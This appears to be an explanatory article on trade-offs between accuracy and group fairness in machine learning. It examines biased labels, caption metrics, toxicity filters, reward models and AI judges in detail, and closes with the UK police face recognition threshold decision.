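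A run in which fairness and accuracy both get worse shows that the method failed. It isn't evidence that the two conflict, since the original model was better on both. Cruz and Hardt found with their 11,000 models that comparing fairness methods without equalizing the starting models can also make a trade-off look worse or better than it is. Chen and colleagues scored every method against the recorded labels, so they couldn't detect cases in which the fairer model was closer to the truth.

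### Separating the limits of the data from the faults of the model

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to tell a poor model from an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and parity. Aleatoric discrimination comes from the data and would remain even with the best possible model, unlimited examples and unlimited computing power, as long as the features stayed the same. Epistemic discrimination is how far an actual model falls short of that best possible model.

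Suppose a model has an error of 24% at a gap of 5 points. The best possible classifier would have an error of 22% at that gap, and 18% with no limit on the gap. A better algorithm might therefore cut the model's error by up to 2 points without widening the gap. The other 4 points come from limiting the gap, and no algorithm using these features can remove them without widening it.

To estimate the best possible frontier, Wang and colleagues first train a classifier to predict each person's group and outcome together. Its probabilities limit which error rates any rule could produce in each group. The method then looks for the highest accuracy that respects these limits and keeps the gap below a chosen level. There are infinitely many limits, so the algorithm starts without them, finds the best answer, adds the limit that this answer violates most, and repeats. Stopping early overestimates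 the best accuracy, so the result is an upper bound. When Wang and colleagues left out these limits, the estimated best accuracy was close to 100% at every gap.

On the Adult and COMPAS datasets, two existing fairness methods came very close to the bound. Wang and colleagues conclude that inventing new methods for such datasets brings diminishing returns. However, they trained and tested on the same full dataset to imitate having unlimited data, so a developer with a few thousand records would end up further from the bound.

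They then erased each value for women in Adult and African-American defendants in COMPAS with a probability of 10%, 50% or 70%, keeping the probability at 10% for men and white defendants. They filled each blank with the most common value. As more values went missing, the best possible frontier got worse, and so did the accuracy of the fairness method they tested. A developer in this position would gain more from recovering the missing values than from trying another algorithm.

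"More data" can therefore mean more people or better information about each person. Adding people with the same facts recorded helps a model get closer to its limit, which reduces the epistemic part. Only better information about each person, such as records with fewer blanks or a more informative test, changes the limit itself.

Wang and colleagues' method assumes the recorded outcomes are true. For the lender with the biased loan officers, it would give a lowest error of 21% without parity and 23% with it, and under its assumptions the 2-point difference would come from the data. The data produce that difference only because the labels are wrong, so better features wouldn't remove it.

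### The objection to treating fairness as a cost

Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, object to the question itself. Researchers write about the "cost of fairness" and rarely about the "cost of accuracy", although the same curve shows both, and this wording makes fairness the side that needs a justification. The lender with 200 applicants could say that parity adds 6 errors, or that avoiding those 6 errors leaves a 30-point gap in approval rates.

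Their deeper objection is that the labels can be wrong because of past discrimination. In the United States, lenders long denied loans to qualified Black applicants, and records of those decisions mark creditworthy people as bad risks. If accuracy means agreement with such records, a trade-off between accuracy and fairness is a trade-off between past unfairness and fairness. Cooper and Abrams also object to equating fairness with equal rates, because this leaves no room for measures such as affirmative action that treat groups differently to make up for past disadvantage. They also point out that a study of single decisions misses later effects, such as the possibility that detaining a defendant makes a future arrest more likely.

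Some of the researchers being criticized had already conceded part of this criticism. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate" utility because it ignores long-term effects, and they mention alternatives to the task itself, such as replacing detention with supervision. Wick and colleagues share the worry about labels but still consider the earlier trade-off results sound under the assumptions behind them.

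The objection to the labels is also stronger in some uses than in others. Whether two photographs show the same person doesn't depend on how anyone treated that person in the past, so past injustice in the labels can't explain a conflict between accuracy and parity in face matching. The objection applies much more to a record of which job applicants a manager hired. Plotting total error against group disparity doesn't assume that accuracy and parity conflict, because a candidate that improves both will dominate the rest. The plot is misleading when bad labels make that candidate look less accurate than it is.

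Cooper and Abrams also reject Dutta and colleagues' recommendation to collect more facts about a badly served group. Doing so can mean more surveillance of people the authorities already watch closely, while the better served group gives up nothing. They suggest asking how much surveillance is tolerable and whether a few well-chosen facts would be enough. Filling gaps in a hospital's own records is easier to defend on these grounds than asking one group of patients for new information.

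### Telling the cases apart

An evaluator who sees a conflict on the plot can check the models first, because this needs no new data. If applying group-specific thresholds to the most accurate available model gives a curve below and to the left of the original candidates, poor models caused at least part of the conflict.

The evaluator next checks the labels, but only for the people about whom the two candidate rules disagree, since only they can make the rules differ in accuracy. In the example with biased loan officers, the rules disagree about 100 strong applicants in group B, of whom 40 would repay according to the records. Suppose the evaluator picks 50 of the 100 at random, establishes whether each would actually repay, and finds that 40 would. That is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 69% to 91%. Since more than half would repay, approving them is the more accurate choice, and the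 apparent loss of accuracy from parity came from errors in the records.

Establishing the truth is harder when the decision determines whether the outcome can be observed. Nobody knows whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid, so the lender may have to approve some applicants it would otherwise reject and wait to see whether they repay. An independent panel can recheck a medical diagnosis or a hiring decision, as long as its members don't see the original label or share the original bias.

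If rechecking is impossible, the pattern in the data can still rule out some explanations. In *How to be Fair?*, a follow-up to the study of label and selection bias, Favier and Calders discuss conditions that data must meet if bias has corrupted an originally fair distribution. If random flips explain the gap in the lender's example, the recorded repayment rate of B's applicants should be the same fraction of A's at every level of strength. The data meet this condition, since B's rate is half of A's for both strong applicants (40% against 80%) and weak ones (10% against 20%). If the rates for weak applicants had been equal, random flips could not have been the whole explanation. A matching pattern is weaker evidence, because a real difference between the groups could produce the same pattern.

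If the labels prove reliable, the evaluator can check the features for missing values and for the kind of skew that Liang and colleagues found in hospital records. Better information about the badly served group might reduce these problems. But if the features are equally good across groups and the base rates differ, better information won't remove the conflict between accuracy and demographic parity, since even a perfect predictor would fail to satisfy demographic parity.

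The remaining conflict may be too small to matter. The evaluator should measure it at the operator's actual capacity and count the people affected. In Johnson County's programme, losing one percentage point of precision would mean reaching five fewer people at risk for every 500 contacted.

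## Scoring tools that are accurate yet unfair, or fair yet brittle

Developers can't read every output of the systems they build, so they use other programs to score the outputs. These scoring tools, such as a metric for image captions, a toxicity filter or an AI judge that picks the better of two chatbot answers, can also be candidates on the plot. A tool's error is how much it disagrees with human judgement, for example how often it labels a comment differently from the people who read it. Its group disparity is how much that error differs between groups of people. The groups may be people who wrote the text, such as speakers of a dialect, or people the text is about.

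A scoring tool is harder to check than a loan screener. A borrower eventually repays or defaults, but no later event settles whether a comment was offensive, so a tool that copies biased annotators looks accurate when tested against their labels. A developer who uses the tool's scores to choose among 20 systems may then pick a biased one, and training a system to raise its score may teach it the same bias.

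### Gender bias in caption metrics

Older metrics such as BLEU-4, CIDEr and SPICE score an image caption by comparing its words with captions that people wrote for the same image. CLIPScore needs no human captions because it uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to measure how well the caption fits the image. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) compared these metrics with expert ratings. CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 51.5 with the ratings, where 100 means perfect agreement, and BLEU-4 had 30.8.

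They then tested the metrics for gender bias:

1. They collected 92,049 images of men and women, covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects.
2. For each image they wrote two captions that differed only in gender, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist".
3. For each profession, activity or object, they counted how often the metric gave the correct caption the higher score, separately for images of women and of men.
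4. They called the metric biased on that concept if the two accuracies differed significantly.

| Metric | Agreement with people | Concepts with gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 30.8 | 0% |
| CIDEr | 43.9 | 0% |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 0% |
| CLIPScore | 51.5 | 55% |
| CLIPScore + CIDEr | 53.8 | 0% |

CLIPScore showed bias on 55% of concepts, far more than the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce. It was more accurate for women on the concepts "necklace" and "makeup artist", and for men on "miner" and "basketball". However, the percentage doesn't show how large the gaps in accuracy are.

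Without the last row, the frontier consists of SPICE and CLIPScore, and an evaluator would have to give up either agreement or parity. The sum of CLIPScore and CIDEr dominates all the other candidates and moves the frontier, so the conflict came from the limited choice of metrics. Adding SPICE to CLIPScore raised agreement further, to 55.1, but Qiu and colleagues report no bias result for that combination.

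The zeros in the table are less impressive than they look because the test guarantees them. Every reference caption includes the person's gender ("a photo of a woman who is a dentist"), so a metric that counts matching words always scores the correct caption higher. In one example, CIDEr gives the correct caption 0.61 and the wrong one 0.33, a large enough difference to outweigh CLIPScore's preference in the combined score. Real reference captions may use only "a person", and without reference captions, neither CIDEr nor the combined metric can be computed. Developers who have no human captions and therefore use CLIPScore gain nothing from the new frontier.

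### How a biased metric affects the systems it scores

Qiu and colleagues also examined what happens when developers rely on CLIPScore, using captions from FIBER, a model that got the person's gender wrong in 6.3% of their images. They corrected the captions by swapping "man" and "woman" where needed. CLIPScore gave both versions the same average, 66.2, and scored the uncorrected caption higher 53.7% of the time. On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the CLIPScore averages were 76.3 and 76.2, while CIDEr rose from 132 to 147 with the correction. A developer using CLIPScore alone would have had no reason to choose the corrected captions.

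They then trained FIBER further, using CLIPScore as the reward. Its CLIPScore on their images rose from 69.7 to 72.7, but its gender errors also rose, from 6.3% to 6.8%. That increase is statistically significant but small, about one extra error in 200 images. On COCO, gender errors went from 1.4% to 1.6% with CLIPScore as the reward, 1.2% with CIDEr and 1.3% with the combined metric. All three results fall within the interval around the original 1.4%, which runs from 0.9% to 1.9%, so we can't tell from COCO which reward is fairer.

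### Toxicity filters and African American English

Several studies have found that toxicity filters flag posts in African American English (AAE) more often than other posts. In *Fairly Accurate*, Kovatchev, Gupta and colleagues (2022) tried to narrow this gap on a dataset of 24,783 tweets that annotators had marked as hateful, offensive or neither. They used a separate program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words.

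Their training method minimizes both the overall loss and the squared difference between the losses for the two dialect groups. A setting α, between 0 and 1, determines the weight on overall accuracy. Like YOTO, the method learns the whole frontier at once. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025), the version published three years later, describes the method as a network that generates the filter's weights for whatever α the user chooses.

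The 2022 paper gives these results for a filter built on the language model BERT.

| α | Total error | Error, AAE | Error, other tweets | Gap, in points | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accuracy only) | 8.0% | 11.9% | 5.7% | 6.1 | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 9.4% | 7.6% | 1.8 | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| 0 (parity only) | 8.5% | 8.6% | 8.5% | 0.1 | 8.8% | 7.3% |

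Closing the gap raised total error by only 0.5 points, compared with 2.1 and 2.6 points for two older types of network. The false positive rates come from test tweets, but the error rates appear to come from the training tweets, because the paper elsewhere reports the same error rates alongside false positive rates labeled as training results.

The false positive rate for AAE fell, but it covers too few tweets to show that the filter learned to leave AAE speakers alone. The annotators had marked 97% of the AAE tweets as toxic, against 75% of the others, which left only 302 harmless AAE tweets out of 9,027. False positives therefore make up about 4% of the first filter's errors on AAE. The rest are tweets that the annotators called toxic and the filter let through.

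So the filter closed the accuracy gap mainly by flagging more AAE tweets. The published rates imply that the share of AAE tweets it flagged rose from about 86% to 89%, while the share of other tweets fell from 72% to 71%. The gap in flagging rates grew from about 13 points to 18.

Whether that is progress depends on how accurately the annotators labeled the tweets. Kovatchev and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call AAE tweets offensive. Some of the 97% are therefore probably harmless tweets that were mislabeled, and a filter that matches the labels equally well for both dialects will remove more of them. The loan officers' biased records pose the same problem, and equal accuracy doesn't solve it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk and leave the correction of labels to future work. An evaluator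 could have AAE speakers relabel a sample of tweets before relying on either axis.

Gupta and colleagues' figures differ from those in the 2022 paper, with 88.8% accuracy and a gap of 5.9 points for the ordinary BERT filter. At the same total accuracy, their training penalty reduced that gap by 0.9 points more than an earlier penalty that targets false negatives. They also balanced accuracy between comments about women and comments about men. This test groups comments by whom they are about, so a filter could pass it and still treat commenters unequally.

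### Calibration that looks good only on average

Platforms often act on a filter's score as well as its decision. They may remove comments with very high scores automatically and send uncertain ones to a human moderator. This works only if the scores are calibrated for every group. Surana (2026) tested calibration on 20,000 online comments, grouped by the identity they mention, such as black, Muslim or female, in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*.

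The measure is expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. The evaluator sorts comments into 15 bins by score, finds each bin's difference between the average score and the share of comments that are actually toxic, and averages the differences, giving fuller bins more weight. Surana compared ordinary training with two fairness methods. Reweighting gives more weight to comments from rare groups, and group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) keeps shifting weight to whichever group currently has the highest loss.

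| Training | All comments | No identity mentioned | Range over eight identity groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.039 to 0.144 |
| Reweighting | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.074 to 0.257 |
| Group DRO | 0.134 | 0.118 | 0.104 to 0.145 |

The ordinary filter looks almost perfectly calibrated because 91% of the comments mention no identity. Its calibration error is higher in all eight identity groups. Group DRO removed the significant differences between groups, but only by making the scores unreliable for everyone. Seven of the eight groups have a higher calibration error than they had under ordinary training, so this is levelling down. (The 0.134 for all comments doesn't fit the other figures in its row, since pooling groups can't raise this measure above their weighted average.)

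A plot of total error against the calibration gap would not show how these scores perform in use. With the ordinary filter, sending the least certain 30% of comments to moderators cut the error rate on the rest from 5.4% to 0.8%. With Group DRO, sending uncertain comments to moderators raised the error rate on the rest, because the filter's confidence no longer tracked whether it was right. Both fairness methods also gave scores above 0.99 to between 1.5% and 4.3% of harmless comments about the three groups Surana examined, while the ordinary filter scored none of them that high. A platform that automatically removes everything above 0.99 would therefore remove harmless comments about these groups only if it used one of the fairness methods.

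The ordinary filter's error rate was 20 points higher on comments that mention white people than on comments that mention no identity, and still 11 points higher after moderators handled the 30% of comments it was least certain about. It made many of these errors with high confidence, including some on anti-racist remarks and plain descriptions, such as a comment that someone's skin is white. Setting a separate threshold for each group worked well on census data, but here it widened the gap for comments that mention Muslims and reduced the 20-point gap by only 0.2 points, because no threshold can separate harmless comments from toxic ones that have the same score.

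The size of the calibration gaps is uncertain. The eight groups have only 83 to 566 comments each, and with so few in each bin, even a perfectly calibrated filter would show some error. The measured error under ordinary training falls from 0.144 in the smallest group to 0.039 in the largest, which is roughly the pattern that noise would produce. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports a similar problem in detecting faked images. Correcting the estimator removed significant calibration gaps between groups and reduced every group's measured error by a factor of two to four. That estimator mishandled tied scores, and Surana used a different method, but both cases suggest checking a calibration gap against the gap that random groups of the same size would show.

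Surana's filter was also brittle. On social media posts it had not trained on, its area under the curve fell from 0.94 to 0.56, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At that level, Surana notes, an evaluator can learn nothing from comparing the groups. The study used one small language model, so larger filters may behave differently.

### Four commercial moderation services

Most platforms buy a filter instead of training one. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested moderation services from OpenAI, Google (Perspective and Google Cloud Natural Language) and Clarifai. They used comments that mention a gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation, and 1,147 political comments from Reddit. For each characteristic, they compared how often each service flagged comments about the majority group with how often it flagged comments about everyone else.

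OpenAI's service had the largest gaps and Google Cloud's the smallest. All four services did worst on sexual orientation, where OpenAI's gap was 13 points. Its gaps for gender and ethnicity were 7 and 5 points. Among comments that mention both gender and ethnicity, the gender gap fell to about 4 points and the ethnicity gap rose to about 10, so checking one characteristic at a time can miss a problem.

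These are gaps in flagging rates (demographic parity), not in error rates, so even a perfectly accurate filter would show one if people post more abuse about gay people than about straight people. Achara and Chhabra partly allowed for this by repeating the comparison on comments with a negative attitude toward the group, and OpenAI's service still had the largest gaps. But they don't report how often each service was wrong, so this study alone isn't enough to place the four services on a plot of error against disparity.

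Google Cloud's small gaps between groups may not be much of an achievement, because its service flagged a much higher share of comments than the others did, and a filter that flags nearly everything flags every group at nearly the same rate. Its share was higher partly because it covers 16 categories, some of which may have little to do with safety. Its gaps were close to those of a program that labels comments at random, which the study used as its standard of perfect fairness.

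The ranking also depends on the threshold. Achara and Chhabra flagged a comment when any score reached 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.7 made Perspective's results fairer and Google Cloud's less fair. They also found that rewording a comment could change how a service classified it. A gap measured on one set of phrasings may therefore not hold on another. An evaluator could include several wordings of each comment and report how much the gap varies. OpenAI and the other providers may have since replaced the versions tested.

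### Reward models and dialect

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers to imitate human preferences. Developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, so an error in the reward model can affect everything the chatbot writes. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with one answer that people should prefer and one they should reject. They compared the original texts, in mainstream American English, with versions that a rule-based program had translated into African American English.

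All 17 models agreed less often with the human preferences on the AAE versions. The drop averaged 4 points and was statistically significant for 12 models. One prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN. In mainstream English, a model correctly scored the refusal higher, but in AAE it preferred the answer that supplied a PIN.

If half the texts are in each dialect, three of the 17 are on the frontier of total error against the gap.

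| Reward model | Accuracy, mainstream English | Accuracy, AAE | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-20b-reward | 89% | 85% | 4 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 83% | 81% | 2 |
| reward-model-Mistral-7B-instruct-Unified-Feedback | 74% | 73% | 1 |

The first model has the largest gap of the three and is the most accurate in both dialects. A developer who chose the third for its smaller gap would give AAE speakers a reward model that is wrong 27% of the time instead of 15%. The second and third models' gaps were also not statistically significant.

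Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models score AAE text lower in general. On the machine translations, all 17 models scored the mainstream version higher. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAE and two showed no clear preference. The machine translations may therefore have lost points partly because they read awkwardly. AAE-speaking reviewers had rated one of the two translation methods 3 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test is decisive. The drop in accuracy was measured only on the translations, and it assumes that people would prefer the same answer after translation.

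Research with real AAE text suggests that awkward translation isn't the whole explanation. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that all six language models it tested favoured mainstream continuations even after text in AAE, with grammar as the strongest trigger. It also warns that synthetic AAE understates the effect. The experiment measured which words the models predict, not how they score answers, but developers usually build reward models from language models of this kind. Mire and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models, which scored mainstream answers higher even when the prompt was in AAE. Training on those scores would push a chatbot away from the user's dialect. Some users may want that, since AAE speakers in a study that Mire and colleagues cite rated an AAE chatbot as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

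### Bias about people and bias about answers

AI judges, language models that developers prompt to grade or compare answers, tend to favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer or because it came from a related model. These well-known biases don't involve any group of people. They add to a judge's total error, on the horizontal axis, but create a disparity only if they affect one group more than another. For example, a preference for long answers might create a disparity in essay grading if second-language students wrote shorter essays.

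*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) measured bias against speakers rather than bias against their text. It gave ten language models text in different dialects and compared the probabilities they assigned to positive and negative adjectives relevant to housing. All ten penalized AAE and Nigerian Pidgin relative to standard American English. A model with this bias would be a poor choice for screening tenants, but the result doesn't show how it would grade a correct answer written in AAE. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that dialect bias grows when a model sees two texts together, as an AI judge often does.

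*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that several earlier studies found judges give lower scores to text in languages with little training data. Chatbots may write worse answers in those languages, so lower scores alone are not evidence of bias. To check for bias, an evaluator should measure how far the judge's scores depart from ratings by people who speak each language, then compare those gaps across languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* also describes evidence that judges favour text that is more predictable to them. If that is the cause, the same preference that makes a judge favour its own writing would also lower its scores for dialects and smaller languages.

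An evaluator can separate these biases by changing one thing at a time. Swapping the order of two answers reveals position bias. Rewriting an answer in another dialect, with the same content and about the same length, reveals dialect bias if speakers of that dialect do the rewriting.

### Calibrating a judge group by group

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) proposes correcting many biases at once, without retraining the judge. Suppose a judge is 80% confident that the first of two answers is better. Among the pairs where the first answer is also the longer one, people prefer it only 65% of the time. The judge is then overconfident by 15 points in that group. For a group g, the paper defines the bias as the largest such discrepancy over all levels of confidence:

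bias = max over bands I of | average of (Y − f) among cases in g with f in I |

where Y is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and f is the judge's confidence in it. The correction, called multicalibration, adjusts f until the discrepancy is small in every group at once. It can even help with groups that nobody has named, as long as the numerical representation of the text captures the pattern of the judge's errors. Naming the group gives a stronger guarantee.

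The paper reports lower calibration error and better predictions on five benchmarks. Its named groups are position, length and model family, so these results are not evidence that the method is fair to people. The mathematics would allow an author's dialect or language to be used as a group, but with two problems. First, the guarantee is weaker for rare groups. When confidence scores are similar, it permits about five times as much bias for a group that makes up 1% of comparisons as for one that makes up 25%. Second, the method calibrates the judge to human preferences, so if the annotators were biased against a dialect, a perfectly calibrated judge would reproduce that bias.

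### Training a reward model under a fairness constraint

Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, limit the gap between groups when they train the reward model. They penalize any gap above the limit and keep increasing the penalty for as long as the gap exceeds it. The groups can consist of users or of people the prompt describes.

Their definitions differ from the usual ones. A "yes" here means the reward model agrees with the human choice, so their version of demographic parity requires equal average confidence in the answer people preferred. That is close to equal accuracy, and it avoids the usual objection that a perfect predictor fails demographic parity. To save computation, the method compares every group with one reference group, which for ten groups takes 9 comparisons instead of the 45 needed to compare all pairs. But if each group may differ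 from the reference by 2 points, two of them can differ from each other by 4.

Choi and colleagues prove that the trained reward model stays within its limits up to a margin, part of which shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size. They also prove that a fairer reward leads to a fairer chatbot, and that a Pareto frontier of reward models exists. Knowing that the frontier exists is of little practical help, since a developer needs to know where it lies.

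They report less demographic bias in several language models, with equal or better quality. On US census data about employment, the method cut the demographic parity gap from 3.7 points to 0.7, while accuracy went from 87.7% to 88.9%. A post-processed model had a gap of 2.6 points and an accuracy of 87.9%. The accuracy differences are within the variation between runs. As with other fairness methods, a fair comparison would also set group thresholds on the new model's own scores, as Cruz and Hardt recommend.

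## Choosing a point on the frontier and defending it

The frontier rules out bad options, but C1, C2, C3 and C5 are all on it, and the plot alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. Someone has to decide how much extra error a smaller gap is worth, and then justify that decision to the people it affects and sometimes to a court.

### Three rules for choosing

One way to decide is to put a price on the gap. The evaluator sets a weight *w* and picks the candidate with the lowest value of

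total error + *w* × gap

with both measured in percentage points. C1's value is 6.5 + 15*w* and C2's is 7.5 + 5*w*, so the two are level when *w* is 0.1. The same calculation puts C2 level with C3 at 0.9, and C3 level with C5 at 6.9.

The evaluator can instead cap the gap and choose the most accurate candidate that meets the cap. Or they can allow some margin above the lowest total error and choose the candidate with the smallest gap within that margin.

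| Choice | Weight on the gap | Cap on the gap, in points | Error allowed above the lowest, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | below 0.1 | 15 or more | under 1 |
| C2 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 5 to under 15 | 1 to under 2.8 |
| C3 | 0.9 to 6.9 | 3 to under 5 | 2.8 to under 23.5 |
| C5 | above 6.9 | under 3 | 23.5 or more |

A weight is easier to judge when expressed as a number of people. In the example's population of 1,000, one point of total error is 10 people misclassified, so a weight of 0.5 means accepting up to 5 more errors for each point taken off the gap. Weights above 0.9 are hard to defend here because the moves they justify, to C3 and then C5, are levelling down.

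Choosing by weight can also miss a candidate that choosing by cap would select. Suppose a sixth candidate had an error of 7.2% and a gap of 12 points. Nothing dominates it, since C1 has a larger gap and C2 a higher error. But C1 beats it at any *w* below 0.23 and C2 beats it at any *w* above 0.04, so no weight selects it. This can happen with a handful of finished products, but not along the best threshold rules for a single model, at least for the linear disparity measures whose trade-off curves Zeng and colleagues proved convex.

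An outsider can check a cap on disparity without knowing how anyone values errors. In 1978, US agencies adopted one for hiring called the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender with 200 applicants would fail that test at its most accurate setting, where it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B. It would pass if it approved 60% of group A and 50% of group B, which would raise total error from 27% to 28%.

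The weakness of a cap is that a small difference in the measured gap can decide whether a candidate passes, and sampling error can easily produce such a difference. With only 100 people from group B in the test, for instance, nobody could be confident that C2, with its measured gap of 5 points, met a cap of 6.

A different problem with capping lost accuracy is that the evaluator tends to give up the full amount allowed. With a cap of 3 points, the evaluator chooses C3 over C2 even though nobody in group B gains. The evaluator can prevent this by accepting a further loss of accuracy only if the worst-off group's errors fall.

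Another solution is to weight errors by group and leave the gap out of the formula. If an error in group B counts *k* times as much as an error in group A, C1's errors add up to 45 + 20*k* and C2's to 63 + 12*k*. C2 is better when *k* is above 2.25. No value of *k* favours C3 or C5, because neither makes fewer errors than C2 in either group. To justify choosing C2 this way, the operator has to explain why an error is more than 2.25 times as bad for someone in group B. One reason might be that a rejected borrower in B has fewer other lenders to turn to.

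### Who sets the weight

Whoever sets the threshold also decides how much weight to give group disparity relative to total error, often without writing it down. This may be a developer, a buyer or a public authority, and they usually don't bear the consequences of the errors. An alternative is to ask the public, but the question has to be specific.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that a UK public consultation found strong support for police face recognition but also a need for stronger safeguards. These findings don't show how many extra errors people would accept for a smaller gap between groups.

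In the 2007 experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, some subjects chose equality even though it left everyone with less money. Their choice was much like the one between C3 and C2, but people may feel differently about wrongful arrests or missed tumours than about money. A survey to guide an operator could show people the errors in each group under two candidates, such as 45 and 20 under one and 63 and 12 under the other, and say what happens to a person when the system is wrong.

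### The UK police threshold

British police have already had to make this choice. When they have a picture of an unknown suspect, such as from CCTV or a phone, they can search it against about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, made by Cognitec, returns the photographs whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold returns more of the people police are looking for, but also more innocent people.

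The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test that the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory used pictures of 401 people, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs. The gallery had equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The person was in the gallery in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914. Any match in the second set is false, so the false positive rate is the share of those searches that returned a match.

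| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the high rate for Black people comes almost entirely from women, since the rate for Black men was 0.4%. The rate also varied with age. It was 0.1% for people aged 42 or over and between 2.2% and 5.2% for younger groups. The rate for Black women was almost 100 times the 0.1% for white women. That ratio is very uncertain because the standard error of the white women's rate is as large as the rate itself, but the 95% interval for Black women, about 5% to 15%, still shows a clear difference between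 the two groups.

The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to *Police*, a minister's written answer to Parliament (Jones, 2026). Police chiefs learned of the bias that September. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, revealed that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order the following month after forces complained. The higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches returning a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The Home Office published the test results in December 2025.

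### The police's reasons and the critics'

The police gave two reasons for going back, the first of which was effectiveness. The council's documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness", and forces complained that a tactic that used to work now produced few useful results. The police lead for the database, quoted by DESIblitz, said the council had acted to protect the public from people who could cause harm.

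The second reason was that people check what the software returns. A trained operator compares the photographs, then an investigating officer reviews the match and is supposed to find other evidence before acting. After learning of the bias, the police reissued their training and guidance on these checks.

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only to people who accept its biases. He called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Liberty (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that the police had kept using a system they knew was biased.

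Local officials who oversee the police were almost as critical. *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, by Preston, Lowe and colleagues, describes a "concerning in-built bias". Quinn reports in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* that the officials accepted that no individual case had shown harm so far, but put this down to luck more than design.

Others objected to the secrecy. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Ministers first heard of it in October 2024, the month the council reversed its order. So neither the regulator nor the people at risk of a false match had a say when the police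 chose a point on the frontier.

### The accuracy cost that nobody stated

The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how the higher threshold affected accuracy, because those percentages count lists, not correct identifications. In 1,000 searches, the change removed about 420 lists. If those lists held only false leads, removing them reduced the system's errors, but if the person the police wanted was on every one, the police lost about 420 identifications. The published figures don't show how many of the removed lists included that person.

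On the laboratory's images, raising the threshold could even reduce total error. If half of all searches are for someone in the gallery, total error is 16.4% at a threshold of 0.7, 6.8% at 0.75, 1.9% at 0.8, 1.4% at 0.85 and 4.1% at 0.9. A threshold of 0.85 then dominates every lower one in the table on total error and the gap in false positives between ethnic groups. Total error is lower at 0.85 than at 0.8 unless more than about 61% of searches are for people in the gallery.

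Raising the threshold further, to 0.9, removed every false positive but created another gap between groups. At that setting, the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

The police can reasonably reply that their pictures are much worse than the laboratory's. The volunteers' faces were in focus and large in the frame, whereas a CCTV image may be dark, blurred or taken from above. Poor images tend to produce lower similarity scores, so a higher threshold probably loses more correct matches in real investigations than it did in the test.

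The police could measure that loss. They could take solved cases in which they know who was in the picture, rerun the original images at both thresholds and count how often the right person appears. They could then repeat the searches with that person's photographs removed from the gallery to find the false positive rate for each group. This would let them choose between the two thresholds by comparing how many suspects each one misses and how many people it wrongly lists.

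The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the system uses. But the Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches when that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's table, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower have a hit rate that high, and at those thresholds the false positive rate for Black women is about 10% or more.

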